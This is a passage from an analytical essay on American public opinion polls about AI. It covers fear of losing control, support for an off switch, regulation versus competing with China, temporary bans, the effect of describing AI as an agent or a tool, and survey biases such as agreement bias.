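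Registered voters are split when asked directly about losing control to AI. Fox News asked 1,004 of them at the start of March 2026 how concerned they were that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 52% were extremely or very concerned while 47% were not. That 5-point gap is within its margin of error of about 6 points, so it is unclear which group is larger. In the same poll, 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI was eroding trust in what people see and hear in the news and on social media.

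Many people who want AI kept under human control are not very worried about losing that control, and many do not fear extinction. Similarly, most people who want a smoke alarm don't expect a fire, and the alarm costs them little. Support for an off switch is therefore poor evidence that people fear an AI takeover, and a poll about that fear will understate how many want the switch.

The Fox News question also reversed the usual party pattern. Democrats are more worried about the pace of AI, but on this question Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%) were more concerned than voters as a whole. Perhaps something taking control of humans raises a more general conservative fear of losing freedom. This is only one poll, however, and YouGov found Democrats more concerned that a technology would end the human race.

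"Control" can also refer to power in the workplace. The Foundation for American Innovation describes focus groups in which young Americans feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. Someone with that fear might rank the economy above human control, even though they are worried about who has control at work.

AI is becoming more important to voters, from a low base. Navigator Research asked people to choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes but far behind the cost of living, at 61%. The poll for The Argument found AI among the top two issues for only 6% of voters, but it predates most of this rise and counted two issues rather than five.

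Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. If he is right, AI ranks low because the danger seems remote, and a serious accident could change its ranking within weeks.

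### What people would give up for caution

In December 2025, Fox News found that about 80% of voters favoured careful AI development over a race with China. In May 2026, it found that about 80% put the public interest ahead of innovation. But different people seem to make up the two majorities. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those over 65 (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The questions differed, and young people may dislike a race with China without caring much for regulation.

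Two polls from June 2026 had different results by age, though their questions were similar. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Pew Research Center found almost no difference, with 55% of adults under 30 and 59% of those 65 and over more concerned than excited. Their national figures were close, at 56% and 52%. The polls are therefore much stronger evidence that a majority is concerned than that any one generation is more concerned than another.

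The drawback of AI regulation that politicians mention most is the risk of falling behind China. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping America's lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. Republicans were less likely than other voters to choose stricter rules, but more of them chose the rules than opposed them. In a University of Maryland (2025) survey, majorities of both parties accepted that regulation might harm innovation but still favoured all five proposals before Congress that the survey tested.

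Respondents to Politico's September poll were less willing to accept this tradeoff, and split over slowing down. The wording alone could produce a difference of this kind, since "stricter rules" may sound milder than slowing down: a company can obey rules and still move fast. Views could also have shifted between April and September.

Americans are even less willing to share control with other countries. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people for Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation required the United States to cede control. But support for priorities such as child safety and holding companies accountable held up when respondents were told about costs to companies or taxpayers.

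More people accept international cooperation on AI when it sounds less like giving up control. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 55% of likely voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, after reading the opposing argument that such agreements could slow the United States while China continued without restrictions. Many Americans seem to want AI to be controlled by humans, and specifically by Americans, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to govern superintelligence by treaty.

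People also reject some limits on AI despite worrying about jobs. According to Jain, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, which already had the most exposure to AI. Most adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so many of them must think a ban would be worse than losing the jobs, or that it would not work.

### When both options are extreme

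Searchlight also asked people to choose between no further progress in AI and no regulation of it. Neither option suited people who wanted regulated progress, and 36% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies in pairs. One was a ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
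|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required safeguards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Fewer people were unsure about the temporary ban than about Searchlight's choice, probably because this ban could end. But support for the ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was required safeguards. At least 29% of voters preferred the ban to no regulation and safeguards to the ban. They hold a consistent view, ranking safeguards first, the ban second and no regulation last, but a headline based on the 63% would describe them as wanting a ban.

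The institute found the same effect with data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% would ban new ones from their community, but only 38% would when the alternative came with safeguards. So support for a ban depends heavily on what people think will happen without one. If Congress passes no law on AI, the lower figures may be less realistic.

Required safeguards polled well against both alternatives. The safeguards covered biological weapons as well as preventing AI from evading human control, so it is unclear how much of the support was for human control. The bundled statements in the Future of Life Institute's poll have the same problem.

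### Describing AI as an agent or as a tool

People might fear losing control of AI because journalists and companies describe it as if it were a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans recruited through Prolific, none of whom had a background in computing.

Four groups of participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films and products). For each topic, one group read a version that used human-like verbs and presented AI as acting on its own, and the other read a version that presented it as something people use. For example, the second version would say "AI is being used to produce content" instead of "AI is crafting content". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic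 risks from AI.

Before reading, participants rated their agreement with three statements about control: that AI can influence people's opinions, that humans may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. Afterwards they rated three others: that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that future AI may do harm humans cannot control, and that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off.

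| Text | Participants | Average change in agreement, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, as agents | 175 | −0.29 |
| Language models, as tools | 162 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, as agents | 191 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, as tools | 190 | −0.69 |
| Catastrophic risks | 97 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe, probably because the later statements were more alarming and so harder to agree with. The declines therefore don't show that reading reassured anyone, and only the differences between groups are informative about its effect.

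Describing AI as an agent rather than a tool made little difference. With the agent wording, agreement fell by 0.12 points less for language models and 0.06 points more for recommendation systems, an average difference of about 0.03 points. Hou and colleagues calculated that the combined results were about seven times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had the sort of effect they had considered plausible, typically up to half a point. For language models alone, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was only about two, which they count as inconclusive, so the wording could still have a small effect on how people think about chatbots.

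The articles' topic mattered much more. Agreement fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. Judging by the published significance tests, that gap is far too large to be due to chance. People who had just read about film recommendations were probably thinking of those when asked whether humans could turn AI off.

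The articles on catastrophic risks also seem to have raised concern about control. Agreement fell by about 0.2 points less after these articles than after those on language models. Hou and colleagues called the result inconclusive because they compared this group's change with zero, but the other groups are a better benchmark because the later statements were harder to agree with. The evidence for this rise in concern is weaker, but the risk articles also made people clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and about how much safety testing can achieve.

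The experiment covered only a single sitting, and years of reading about machines that "think" could have more effect. It also varied the texts people read but not the survey questions, so it doesn't show whether Fox News would have got a different answer by asking about people losing control of AI instead of AI taking control of people.

The result is mostly reassuring for polls on human control, because calling AI a tool or an agent is unlikely to have created the large majorities. A more serious problem is that people may picture different things when they hear "AI". The same question could produce different levels of concern after a preamble about film recommendations than after one about autonomous weapons.

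### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any survey statement they are given, a tendency called agreement bias. They may do this to be polite, or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The clearest sign is that the same people agree with two conflicting statements, as some did when asked about AI weapons.

In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's report on the survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% must have agreed with both, but that isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since both may well be true. Agreement bias can inflate a majority, but these respondents didn't agree with everything. More of them rejected than accepted the statement that creating AI is wrong regardless of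 the benefits.

Statements that combine a claim with a demand are especially easy to agree with. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 84% of likely voters agreed with a single statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it would probably agree too, so the result doesn't show that 84% think the risk is serious.

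The bias is too small to explain the 86% support for an off switch in the institute's poll. It would have had to add more than 36 points to turn minority support into 86%, but the AIMS answers on regulation suggested it adds only about 4.

About 55% of all AIMS respondents in late 2021 supported banning robot-human hybrids, a majority much more vulnerable to agreement bias. If the bias added 4 points here too, the true figure would be about 51%, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. We could no longer be confident that a majority of Americans wanted the ban, even though most of those with an opinion did.

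### Answers made up on the spot

People also answer survey questions about things they have never considered. Someone asked about "robot-human hybrids" may form an opinion on the spot, based on a film, the sound of the words or earlier questions. The answer is sincere, but they might give a different one next week.

Opinions on hybrids may well be of this kind, since the AIMS survey didn't define the term. The survey also asked about banning sentient AI, a similarly unfamiliar idea, and support for the ban seems to have depended on what the rest of the survey was about.

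Brain chips were also new to most people in 2021. But Pew described what the chip would do and let respondents choose between two opposing views of whether chips cross a line, rather than relying on agreement with a single statement.

The answers also followed religious commitment closely, which random guesses would not have done. A person with no opinion about brain chips can still have settled feelings about surgery or about changing what God made, and those feelings lead to much the same answer whenever someone asks. These opinions are still new, though, and could change if implants became common or a friend got one.

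National figures can stay steady even when individuals change their minds. Every year since 2023, Pew Research Center has found that between 50% and 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. The same people may have stayed concerned, or about as many may have become concerned each year as stopped. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question twice and publish how many changed their answers. Randomized experiments with party labels would separately test whether people drop a view when their own side opposes it.

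### Which majorities hold up

Support for keeping AI under human control changes least with question wording. It is high whether people are asked to agree with a statement, rate its importance or choose between opposing arguments, though the questions with opposing arguments also covered other safeguards. Most people also still prefer caution when it means slower progress. But they tend to worry less about losing control of AI than about jobs, and most voters have more pressing concerns, so a politician could ignore this majority at little risk unless AI keeps becoming more important to voters.

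The preference for required safeguards over either a ban or no regulation also seems firm, though the evidence comes from one advocacy group's poll. Willingness to fall behind China is much less certain because people's answers change depending on the question, and most people do not support giving other countries control. Majorities support stopping AI only when the poll leaves out a milder option.

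People are firmer in refusing a brain chip for themselves than in wanting to ban human-machine hybrids. Their refusal holds across different descriptions of the chip, even though the chip was supposed to improve their concentration or speed up their thinking. How much they care about implants is unknown, because the rankings of worries about AI did not include them.
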